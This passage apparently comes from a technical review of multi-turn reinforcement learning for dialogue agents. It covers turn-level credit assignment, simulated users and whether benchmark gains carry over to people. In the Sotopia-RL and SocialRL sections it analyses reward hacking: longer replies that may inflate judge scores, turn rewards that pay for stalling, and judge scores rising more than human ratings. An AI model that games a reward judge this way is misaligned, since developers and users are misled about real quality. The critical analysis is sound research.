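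Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) encountered this kind of noise in *ArCHer* when they trained a small model to play Twenty Questions. PPO improved steadily only when each update used at least 1,024 games. At the rates in the earlier cost example, 1,024 ten-minute conversations with people would cost $2,560 for each update.

### A learned value for each turn

ArCHer reduces the noise by learning to predict the return from each point in the conversation. It trains two estimates:

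Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

V(s) ≈ the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's own utterances

Here s′ is the situation after the other person replies. The credit for each utterance is its advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the seller can expect a return of 0.80 before speaking and 0.86 after mentioning the workshop that made the chair. The remark gets a credit of 0.06, even if the sale later falls through.

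Each estimate is updated using the one after it, so information about the final price passes back through the conversation. The equations also use only one exchange at a time, so ArCHer can keep learning from conversations generated by older versions of the policy. In Twenty Questions, it reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000.

ArCHer estimates a value for each utterance rather than each token, which keeps the chain of estimates short. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues prove that the error can be up to γ√L times as large with token-by-token estimates, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With 64 tokens and γ = 0.95, that is a factor of 7.6.

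A learned value can also be badly wrong about utterances missing from the training data. When the researchers trained ArCHer on a fixed log of Twenty Questions games, one version scored −20, the worst possible return, because nothing stopped it from choosing questions whose values it had overestimated. A version that stayed closer to the recorded questions scored −14.1, while imitating the best games scored −15.4.

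The researchers tested ArCHer on guessing games, a text adventure and a shopping website. They avoided tutoring and most other dialogue tasks because these required expensive user studies or used scores that didn't directly measure success.

### Playing the conversation forward

A simulated partner makes it possible to measure a remark's effect more directly, by returning to the same point and trying something else. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, built a method called REFUEL on this idea:

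1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies, y and y′, and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations.
4. Training adjusts the policy so that the change in its preference between the replies matches the difference in their scores.

The last step minimises the squared difference between the two sides of this equation:

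(1/η) × [ln(π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)) − ln(π_new(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s))] = R − R′

R and R′ are the final scores, and η controls the size of the update. If one reply leads to a sale at 0.90, the other leads to 0.80, and η is 5, the target for the left-hand bracket is 0.5. The odds of choosing the first reply over the second should rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

Sharing the start of the conversation removes some of the noise. In the ten-remark example, two separate conversations differ in nine remarks besides the one we want to compare. Two continuations from the same point share all the earlier remarks, so only the later ones add noise. Averaged over all ten branching points, this halves the variance of the noise. There is no benefit for the first remark, but the benefit grows toward the end of the conversation.

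Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns about reasoning problems and general topics, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's conversation to the original 8-billion-parameter model's on 500 test prompts.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
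|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Same regression, last turn only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Same regression, starting from recorded conversations | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

The third method also uses the final score, but it starts from histories another model produced, so the policy never learns to deal with the consequences of its own earlier remarks. REFUEL's advantage over both alternatives is modest. The paper also reports that the trained model outperformed the much larger Llama model in long conversations, but the evidence is a lead of three to four points on the last two turns, which could be due to chance.

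*CollabLLM* (2025) uses simulated futures to give each reply its own reward. For a reply m on turn j, the *multiturn-aware reward* is:

reward(m) = the average of R*(conversation | g) over simulated continuations

R* scores the whole conversation, including the continuation, against the user's goal g. In the chair sale, asking how the buyer plans to use the chair would get a high reward if the sales that followed tended to end well.

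Averaging several continuations reduces the noise from later turns, but it takes a lot of computing. If a conversation has ten seller turns, playing it to the end three times after each one would add 135 seller turns. A developer could stop each continuation after two or three turns, but the scorer would have to judge an unfinished negotiation.

Both methods also depend heavily on the simulated partner. If the simulated buyer gives in whenever the seller repeats the price, every simulated future will make repetition look like a good tactic.

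### Preferences between whole conversations

A rater may find it easier to say which of two conversations went better than to give either one a score. Shani and colleagues, whose simulated lessons showed the benefit of comparing complete conversations, also worked out how to turn these comparisons into credit for single turns. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, their value for an utterance is:

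Q(s, a) = E[ P(the finished conversation is preferred to one by policy π′) ]

This quantity is the chance of winning the final comparison if the policy makes this remark and then continues as usual. The comparison policy π′ starts from the beginning of the conversation, so a remark gets little credit for being the best one available in a situation that a better policy would have avoided.

This definition doesn't require the Bradley–Terry assumption that every conversation has a single underlying score. A rater might prefer a lively lesson to a thorough one, a thorough one to a short one, and a short one to a lively one, and no set of scores could reproduce those choices. The algorithm therefore looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other in a direct comparison. Shani and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to such a policy in a simplified setting where it can store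 a separate value for every situation.

Comparing two conversations by sale price gives less information than the prices themselves, since $90 beats $89 just as it beats $60. Even so, a seller trained on comparisons alone in LMRL Gym's Car Dealer did about as well as one trained on the sale price. A comparison still doesn't show which remark led to the higher price, so the policy has to learn this from many pairs of conversations.

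### Adding rewards for single turns

None of these methods requires anyone to define a good remark. Other researchers reward individual turns directly and combine those rewards with the final outcome. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained a sales agent with a reward for sales and compliance, and also used fixed rules to reward or penalise each turn for its length, style and repetition.

The two kinds of reward can differ greatly in size. Suppose the turn-level advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the outcome advantages have one of 1. If we add them and then divide by their combined standard deviation, a turn that is one standard deviation better than average contributes only about 0.1 to the total. The method, called DuCA, standardises each kind separately before adding them:

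A_total = w₁ × (A_turn − mean) / SD + w₂ × (A_outcome − mean) / SD

The same turn now contributes 1 × w₁, and the designer controls the balance through the weights. The method does little to divide the outcome itself, because it gives every turn the undiscounted final reward and only a learned baseline distinguishes one turn from another.

In tests with simulated customers, separate standardisation made almost no difference to the conversion rate, which was 24.44 per cent with it and 24.13 per cent without it, although the compliance score rose from 64.1 to 66.7. Training on complete conversations made a larger difference to the conversion rate, as a version trained on single exchanges converted only 21.64 per cent of customers.

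### Sotopia-RL: credit with hindsight

Sotopia-RL, which Yu and colleagues developed, asks a judge to divide the outcome after reading the finished conversation. GPT-4o first plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and each character gets a goal score G from 0 to 10. GPT-4o then rates how important each of the character's utterances was to the result, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a major one. After rescaling this rating to a number A between 0 and 1, the reward for the utterance is:

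r = G · A

Training the policy requires a reward before anyone knows how the conversation will end. The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict r from the conversation up to and including the utterance. They then used this reward model to train the policy with ordinary single-reply GRPO, comparing 16 possible replies at each point.

Yu and colleagues compared this *direct* method with three other ways of dividing the credit. The table applies all four to an imaginary sale with G = 9, in which the seller makes four remarks with importance ratings of 0, 3, 1 and 2. The last column shows the average goal scores on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios for models trained with a reward that covered only the goal.

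| Method | Reward for each utterance | Rewards in the example | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | G | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular | G for the most important utterance, 0 for the rest | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | A share of G, so that the shares add up to G | 0, 4.5, 1.5, 3 | 6.74 |
| Direct | G · A | 0, 9, 3, 6 | 7.21 |

The model scored 6.76 after it was trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and before reinforcement learning. Only the direct method clearly improved on this score, and the uniform method made the model much worse. A disadvantage of the scaled method is that two equally important remarks share the credit, so each earns less than it would alone.

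The uniform method's poor result is surprising, because a reward model trained on uniform labels predicts the final score from the conversation so far. This is close to what ArCHer's Q does, and ArCHer learned much faster than PPO in Twenty Questions. The noise in the ten-remark example may partly explain the result, since the training conversations covered only 100 scenarios. The paper also describes the method inconsistently. The main text gives every utterance G, but an appendix gives each one G divided by the number of utterances, which would also reward the policy for keeping conversations short.

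Under the direct formula, r can't be negative, so a remark that ruins a negotiation and one that makes no difference can both get 0. If a negotiation fails completely, G is 0 and every remark in it gets 0, including the sensible ones. The reward model can learn that a remark tends to be harmful only if good alternatives get higher rewards in other conversations.

The trained model did much better when the judge labelled each utterance with hindsight. It scored 7.81 with all three of the paper's reward dimensions (goal, relationship and knowledge) when the judge used the whole conversation. When the judge saw only the conversation up to that point, the model scored 6.69, slightly below the imitation model. For example, the judge has to guess whether the seller's question about how the buyer plans to use the chair will help, unless it can read on and see that the buyer mentioned a matching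 table and then accepted a higher price.

But reading the ending doesn't show what would have happened without the question. Four people labelled the utterances in 20 conversations, and their ratings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's. This shows that people and the model give similar ratings of how important remarks seem. To find out whether those remarks caused the result, the researchers would have to go back and replace them, as REFUEL does.

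### Did people see the same improvement?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their improvement does not come from reward hacking. They support this with three tests: changing the partner, changing the judge and asking people to score the conversations.

The full method scored higher than imitation with each of five partners, by between 0.17 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 1.48 points (GPT-4o). Each of five judges also scored it higher than training on the goal alone, by between 0.56 and 0.90 points. These tests make it unlikely that the policy only learned to exploit one model, but the judges may share a bias toward a certain style.

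The human scores are less favourable to the claim:

| Training | Judge's goal score | People's goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL, full method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

The goal-only version improved on SOTOPIA-π by 0.37 according to the judge and 0.39 according to people. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the score by another 0.60 according to the judge, but by only 0.09 according to people.

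The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores rose, which is some evidence against reward hacking. But a correlation shows only whether the two rank conversations similarly. If the judge added a point to every conversation in the new style, the correlation wouldn't change.

The human study is too small to show whether the improvement is real. Two people rated each of 28 conversations per method, while the judge's averages match those for the full test of 140 conversations. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations has a standard error of about 0.67. The true improvement could therefore be zero, or as large as the judge's scores suggest. The results support the claim for the goal-only reward better than for the full method.

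The trained model's behaviour gives some reason for suspicion. Its utterances averaged 77 words, compared with 37 for the imitation model and 52 for the goal-only version, and its conversations almost always ran close to the 20-turn limit. Yu and colleagues interpret this as richer and more sustained interaction, but the judge may just score longer replies higher. The model also became somewhat worse at keeping secrets. Its average secret score across all scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0.

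In another test, the researchers used the reward models only to choose the best of several replies from the imitation model. The full reward model, which had produced the best policy in training, raised the goal score from 6.76 to just 6.85, while a scaled, goal-only one raised it to 7.20. Much of the improvement from training may therefore depend on replies that the imitation model would rarely write, such as very long ones.

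The choice of dimensions and weights also mattered more than the paper's main text implies. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. Adding a fourth dimension, believability, lowered it to 6.30, below the score for imitation.

### SocialRL: a changing set of criteria

In Sotopia-RL, the policy still learns one reply at a time. SocialRL, the system from Wang, Wang and colleagues, trains on whole conversations and also rewards every turn. After each utterance, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions and checks whether the utterance meets them:

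- *Goal advancement* is progress towards the speaker's own goal.
- *Strategic positioning* is a suitable choice of tactic, such as holding firm or making an offer.
- *Relational attunement* is tactful handling of the other person's feelings.
- *Persona consistency* is staying in character.
- *Contextual coherence* is following naturally from what came before.
- *Turn quality* is being concise and natural, without stalling or closing too early.

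The score for each dimension is the share of its criteria that the utterance meets. The reward for turn t is:

R_t = 0.3 × Σ wᵢrᵢ, plus the final outcome if t is the last turn

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and depend on the stage of the conversation, which the language model infers from the context. Early turns give more weight to coherence, character and rapport, middle turns to the goal and strategy, and late turns to closing the conversation without damaging the relationship.

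These turn rewards can add up to more than the reward for the outcome. Suppose success is worth 1 and the seller meets 80 per cent of the criteria on every turn, which adds 0.24 each time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, closing the deal now returns 1.24, while chatting for five more turns first returns about 2.05. The basic formula therefore rewards delay, though the criterion against stalling may prevent it. A reward for the *change* in progress since the previous turn would mostly avoid the problem, because without discounting the changes add up to the same total however long the conversation lasts.

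Wang, Wang and colleagues use PPO because GRPO's group average ignores the current situation, which adds noise. Their approximate formula is:

noise(GRPO) ≈ noise(PPO) + Σ E[ ‖U‖² × (V(s) − b)² ]

U is the direction in which an utterance would change the policy, V(s) is the expected return from the situation, and b is GRPO's baseline for that turn. The extra term grows as V(s) and b move further apart. Under the paper's assumptions, the noise in both methods grows with the number of turns, but GRPO's relative disadvantage may grow, stay the same or shrink. The formula also assumes a perfect value network, so GRPO is better if the network's errors add more noise than the group average does.

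The table compares versions of SocialRL, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then talked to GPT-5.5. The relationship score runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| PPO, final outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| GRPO, outcome and turn rewards | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| PPO, outcome and turn rewards, equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
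| PPO, outcome and turn rewards, changing weights | 63.3% | 0.516 |

The outcome alone was almost useless as a training signal, even though each update used about 1,060 conversations. Turn rewards with GRPO did little better. The improvement required both turn rewards and PPO, which fits the argument about noise. But the researchers repeated the tests five times but did not repeat the training, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

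Some dimensions were more useful than others. The success rate fell to 55.3 per cent without goal advancement and to 56.1 per cent without strategic positioning, but barely changed without turn quality (63.1 per cent). Without relational attunement, the success rate stayed at 61.8 per cent but the relationship score fell to 0.401, so this dimension did roughly what its designers intended.

SocialRL also did better than the earlier methods. ArCHer, the method in the earlier comparison that learned from final outcomes, left the Qwen model slightly below its untrained success rate of 42.3 per cent. Sotopia-RL, which optimised single utterances, raised the success rate but lowered the model's relationship score from 0.311 to 0.260, while SocialRL raised that score to 0.358. Wang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the competing systems themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully.

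Training did not help every model with every partner. On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, it raised the goal score of the Qwen2.5 model from 4.18 to 5.54 out of 10, but lowered the score of a newer Qwen3 model from 6.58 to 5.94 and that of a small Gemma model from 7.05 to 6.22. The paper's average improvement of 9.2 percentage points does not show these losses.

Three people checked the automatic scores but did not compare the agents before and after training. They rated 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.82 for single turns, 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. This is good agreement, but SOTOPIA-π and Sotopia-RL both suggest that training can raise a judge's scores more than human ratings. A blind comparison by people of conversations before and after training would have tested this directly.

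### The designer's theory of conversation

Turn-level rewards can greatly reduce the noise in training. In the ten-remark example, any turn score that correlates with a remark's real effect at more than 0.32 predicts that effect better than the final price does. The annotators' agreement with SocialRL's turn scores doesn't show that the scores correlate this strongly, because the annotators also judged how good a remark seemed rather than how much it changed the outcome.

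The final price and the turn score also make different kinds of error. The final price is a noisy guide to the effect of one remark because it depends on everything else in the conversation. This noise averages out over enough conversations, but a mistaken turn score repeats the same error every time. Suppose the buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the turn scorer rewards the seller for answering frankly. More conversations would show that frank answers lead to lower prices, but they wouldn't change the turn score. The policy would learn to avoid frank answers only if the final price had enough weight in the reward to outweigh the turn score.

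Sotopia-RL makes an assumption of this kind when it instructs the judge that an effective utterance gets a positive response, and that one followed by a negative or neutral response deserves less credit. A seller who holds out for $92 will probably hear a complaint first, even if holding out leads to a better price three turns later, so hindsight helps only if the judge looks beyond the next reply.

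SocialRL bases its weights on the assumption that a conversation should begin with rapport, turn to business in the middle and end on good terms. This sequence draws on Robert Bales's 1950 research on small groups and Mark Knapp's 1978 account of how relationships develop. It may suit a request to a friend, but a buyer at a busy market might prefer to hear the price first. Weights that changed during the conversation beat equal ones, which shows that the theory works for these simulated partners and this judge.

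An example in SocialRL shows how much the definition of success can matter. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit himself and the game speeds up, but the judge gives Ethan 0 because he didn't suggest the solution. When the trained model plays Ethan, Benjamin invites the others to call a timer, Ethan agrees to set one, and the judge gives him 1. The relationship score is the same in both conversations. The other players would probably be happy with either ending, so the difference in score mostly reflects the designer's view that Ethan should take the initiative.

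Methods that derive credit only from the outcome, such as ArCHer and REFUEL, don't need a theory of what makes a remark good, though someone still has to define a good ending. Developers can also use these methods to test such a theory. For example, they could collect 50 moments where the turn scorer rates a frank answer above a counter-question, continue the conversation to the end several times from each reply, and compare the final prices. This would cost little with a simulated buyer, but it would show only how that buyer responds to frankness.

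## Whether the gains carry over to people

Trying out a remark on a simulated buyer is useful only if people would respond similarly, or if the policy learns something that also works with people. These are the third and fourth premises of the argument for training agents in simulation, and both can be false. For example, after training, Lewis and colleagues' negotiation agents earned more points with a simulated partner but reached fewer deals with people. To find out how much the partner matters, researchers have to change only the partner.

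### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran this experiment with an assistant for everyday requests, such as editing a text. Every copy of the assistant began as the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained each copy with GRPO on conversations of up to five exchanges, and the same two judge models scored every conversation from 0 to 10. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. Only the simulated user differed:

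- a role-playing model, with instructions to act as a human user who has a particular goal (the usual method, which needs no human data)
- a role-playing model that takes over after a real person's first message
- a role-playing model with a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience
- a *fitted* model, which the researchers fine-tuned to predict what users wrote in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations

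All four came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, so the fitted user had no advantage in size.

The researchers then tested the assistants in two ways. In WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant writes the next reply, and judge models not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. In the second test, which followed CollabLLM's user study procedure, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two unnamed assistants. For at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side, chose one and continued from it.

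| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing, random trait | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted to real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

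Training against the basic role-playing user made no detectable difference with people (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). Training against the fitted user clearly helped (54.3 to 61.8), and people preferred the assistant trained this way to the one trained against the role-playing user 57.3 per cent of the time.

The study with people included only the simplest role-playing user, so it doesn't show that a better one would also fail. On WildBench, adding real first messages and random traits closed about half of the gap. WildBench may also favour the fitted user somewhat, because its conversations come from WildChat too. The fitted user's advantage was smaller in the writing study, which doesn't have this problem.

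Neither test let an assistant handle a whole conversation alone. In the writing study, people always continued from the better reply, so a bad reply was unlikely to harm the rest of the conversation. The study may therefore understate how large the gap between the assistants would be in separate conversations.

The results also come from small assistants and mostly from open-ended requests. On WildBench, the fitted user's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, while maths and coding showed no clear difference. A much larger assistant might already handle difficult users before training and so have less to gain.

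### Changing the simulated user after training

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulated users it had not trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. In the last row, the simulated user is a model fitted to WildChat conversations with different assistants from a later period. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to help than others.

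| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real first message | Trained with role-playing, random trait | Trained with fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, random trait | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
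| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested only with its training partner, the first role-play-trained assistant seemed as good as the one trained with the fitted user. When tested with the fitted user, it scored 9.6 points lower. The assistant trained with the fitted user had the highest score in every row, even with role-playing users that were absent from its training.

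Suh and colleagues suggest that developers could use this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a study with people. The test correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. But it also showed the role-play-trained assistant improving from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fitted user, while people saw no improvement. The difference in tasks may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that the scores came from the same judges that had supplied the training reward, and changing the conversation partner doesn't remove a judge's bias.

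### Why a cooperative partner teaches so little

A model playing the user usually gives tidy, helpful and fairly predictable answers, so the policy is trained only on the situations those answers create. Real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and lose patience.

Suppose the seller asks how the buyer plans to use the chair. A role-playing buyer might nearly always describe the room and mention a matching table. A real buyer might write "not sure yet" or ignore the question and repeat the offer of $80. A policy trained only with the role-playing buyer has never had to recover from either reply.

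The problem grows as conversations get longer. If one in ten of a person's replies is a kind the simulated partner never gives, about 41 per cent of conversations will include such a reply within five turns, and 65 per cent within ten. The results from Suh and colleagues fit this explanation. When they tested two assistants with the fitted user, the one trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as conversations went on. When they tested with a role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same.

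A more capable role-playing model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained assistant only from 61.3 to 63.3 per cent. Enlarging the fitted user model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent.

Scaling up role-playing models brought a small gain in one direct comparison, although Suh and colleagues conclude that it brings none. The assistant trained with the larger of two newer role-players beat the one trained with the smaller 53.3 per cent of the time, just enough to be statistically significant. Scaling up the fitted users helped much more. A larger fitted model gets better at predicting what people write, while a larger role-player may mainly get better at writing fluent, well-organised messages.

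Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found a similar pattern when they compared assistants prompted to play users with UserLM-8b, a model they fine-tuned on the users' side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it tried to answer its own question, as an assistant would. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94 per cent of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so 80 per cent of the time.

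### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated user that is harder to help is not always more realistic. Naous and colleagues had a GPT-4o assistant help with 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added demands missing from the original task in 44 per cent of conversations, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, so some of the extra difficulty may be artificial.

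*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, first with 451 people playing the customer and then with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

The simulated customers tended to volunteer details early and complain less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, while people were polite in 15 per cent of theirs. It wrote short messages in 1 per cent of turns, compared with 29 per cent for people. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, the agent's success and the customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0.

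UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. This seems to contradict the finding that fitted users make better training partners, but the tasks were different. UserLM-8b was trained on conversations in which people asked ChatGPT for help, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about an order or a flight. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The fitted user in the experiment by Suh and colleagues was larger and played the kind of user it was trained on. Human data therefore probably helps most when it comes from the same kind of conversation as the training task.

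People also disagreed with τ-bench's reward. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward leaves out much of what customers care about. But customers can't see what the agent recorded, and some of τ-bench's answer keys are wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the person or the reward was right in each case.

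Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with three at each of six levels of difficulty. The level depended on how many times out of five a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, so the average simulated success rate was 50 per cent. With people in the United States, it was 45.2 per cent. This small overall difference hid larger ones:

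- On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. Part of this difference is probably chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of five failures in a row.
- On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though the result depends on only three tasks.

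The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent of the time) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent). The simulated results also reflected the Black speakers' experience less accurately. A developer who trained and tested only with simulated customers could easily miss this difference.

### When a simulated user can stand in for a person

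*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) offers more favourable evidence. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents, then rated the assistants. GPT-4o later played the same users, and a judge model rated the assistants in the new conversations. When GPT-4o had basic instructions, the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When it had a profile of each person's habits and preferences, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

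The profiles also made the simulated users write shorter messages. In the maths conversations, the length fell from about 90 words to 24, compared with an average of 16 for people. A conversation with a simulated user given a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for one with a person.

These correlations compare averages over 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations about problems of one difficulty. They show that simulated users can help rank assistants that differ a good deal in quality. A training reward has to score individual conversations, which is harder. When two people worked with the same assistant on the same maths problem, they gave it different ratings 85 per cent of the time. Dou and colleagues also took each simulated user's profile from the real conversation it was meant to imitate, so a developer would need some human conversations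 first.

Adding a few realistic traits to the instructions may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the customers they had observed, some features of its messages became more realistic, but its score on their index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested this on only 50 tasks, and a better prompt might still work.

### Training the simulated person

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to improve the simulated partner too. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop simulated people from drifting out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single reply, which would reward a simulated therapist for saying almost anything.

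They measured consistency in three ways. A judge model checked whether each utterance fitted the character's description, whether it contradicted anything the character had said earlier, and whether the character's answers to questions about itself stayed the same. The first measure is simply the share of utterances that fit:

consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(description, utterance t)

Here T is the number of utterances, and J is 1 if the judge finds utterance t consistent with the description and 0 otherwise. The researchers used these measures as rewards to train models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent.

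Rewarding simulated users for consistency removes an obvious fault, but a consistent character can still be too polite, talkative and predictable. People also change their minds. A chair buyer who starts out determined to pay $80 may decide the chair is worth $88, and a judge could mistake this for a contradiction. A simulated buyer rewarded too strongly for consistency might become impossible to persuade.

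A single score also gives a model little guidance on how to become more lifelike. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, therefore trained a model called DITTO with written criticism:

1. The model answers a prompt, for instance by playing a customer.
2. A judge model scores the answer and explains what was wrong with it.
3. The model tries again with the criticism in front of it, and the judge scores the second answer.
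4. GRPO compares both answers and trains the model to produce the better one from the original prompt alone.

If the judge criticises a simulated buyer's first answer as too polite and gives a blunter second answer a higher score, the model learns to write the blunter answer without the criticism.

Across ten tasks, which included playing users and literary characters, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.533 to 0.726. Ordinary GRPO reached 0.678, so about three-quarters of the gain came from reinforcement learning and the rest from the criticism. On a test of imitating users, DITTO scored 0.930, compared with 0.863 for GRPO and 0.575 for GPT-5.4. These scores measure how well the model imitates people. Finding out whether it is a better training partner would require training an assistant with it and testing that assistant on people, as Suh and colleagues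 did with their fitted user.

### Doctors' verdict on an agent trained with simulated patients

The most favourable evidence for role-playing partners comes from medicine. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash to interview patients by text, make a diagnosis and plan their care. The same model played the patients, in about 57,000 different cases. The agent trained on complete consultations of up to 60 turns.

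The simulated patients were less cooperative than most role-playing users. If the agent asked several questions at once, they answered only the first. Some withheld an important fact unless the agent asked for it directly. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the agent asks which one. The pill is lisinopril, which is causing the swelling. A further 2 per cent of the training cases involved adversarial patients, such as a person who plays down the symptoms of an emergency and resists going to hospital.

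A judge model that knew the correct diagnosis scored each consultation:

reward = 3 × (2/9 × diagnosis + 3/9 × management + 1/9 × (communication + documentation + history-taking + style)) − penalties

Each of the three qualities has a score from 0 to 1, so a perfect consultation earns 3 points. With an adversarial patient, missing a warning sign deducts 3 points, which can cancel the whole reward. Training reduced the share of adversarial consultations with a missed warning sign from 45.5 to 31.5 per cent, according to the same kind of judge.

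Doctors then compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which agent produced which. The cases came from clinicians, and both agents used the same additional software, which other developers had tuned for the original model. The doctors preferred the trained agent in 87.6 per cent of pairs and the original in 10.3 per cent. They preferred the trained agent's information-gathering in 90.7 per cent. They rated its care plan safer in 42.3 per cent of pairs, the original's safer in 3.1 per cent, and the two equally safe in the rest.

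The doctors' preference is good evidence against over-optimisation because it didn't depend on the automatic scoring, which Liévin and colleagues acknowledge favours the trained agent. The preference was also much clearer than the difference the full reward made to Sotopia-RL's human ratings.

But language models played the patients in these consultations, so the doctors' preference can't show how real patients would have responded. Although the doctors found 99 of 100 consultations realistic when they read the transcripts, a real patient might still have misunderstood a question, given a wrong answer or stopped replying.

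Thoroughness was the quality that doctors preferred most clearly, but patients may value it differently. The typical consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns during training, and real patients, unlike simulated ones, may have to answer the extra questions while feeling ill. Cancer specialists who reviewed a separate set of consultations noticed that the agent often asked several questions at once, which might overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer. Patients could say whether they felt understood and knew what to do next, and a later check could show whether they followed the plan and recovered.

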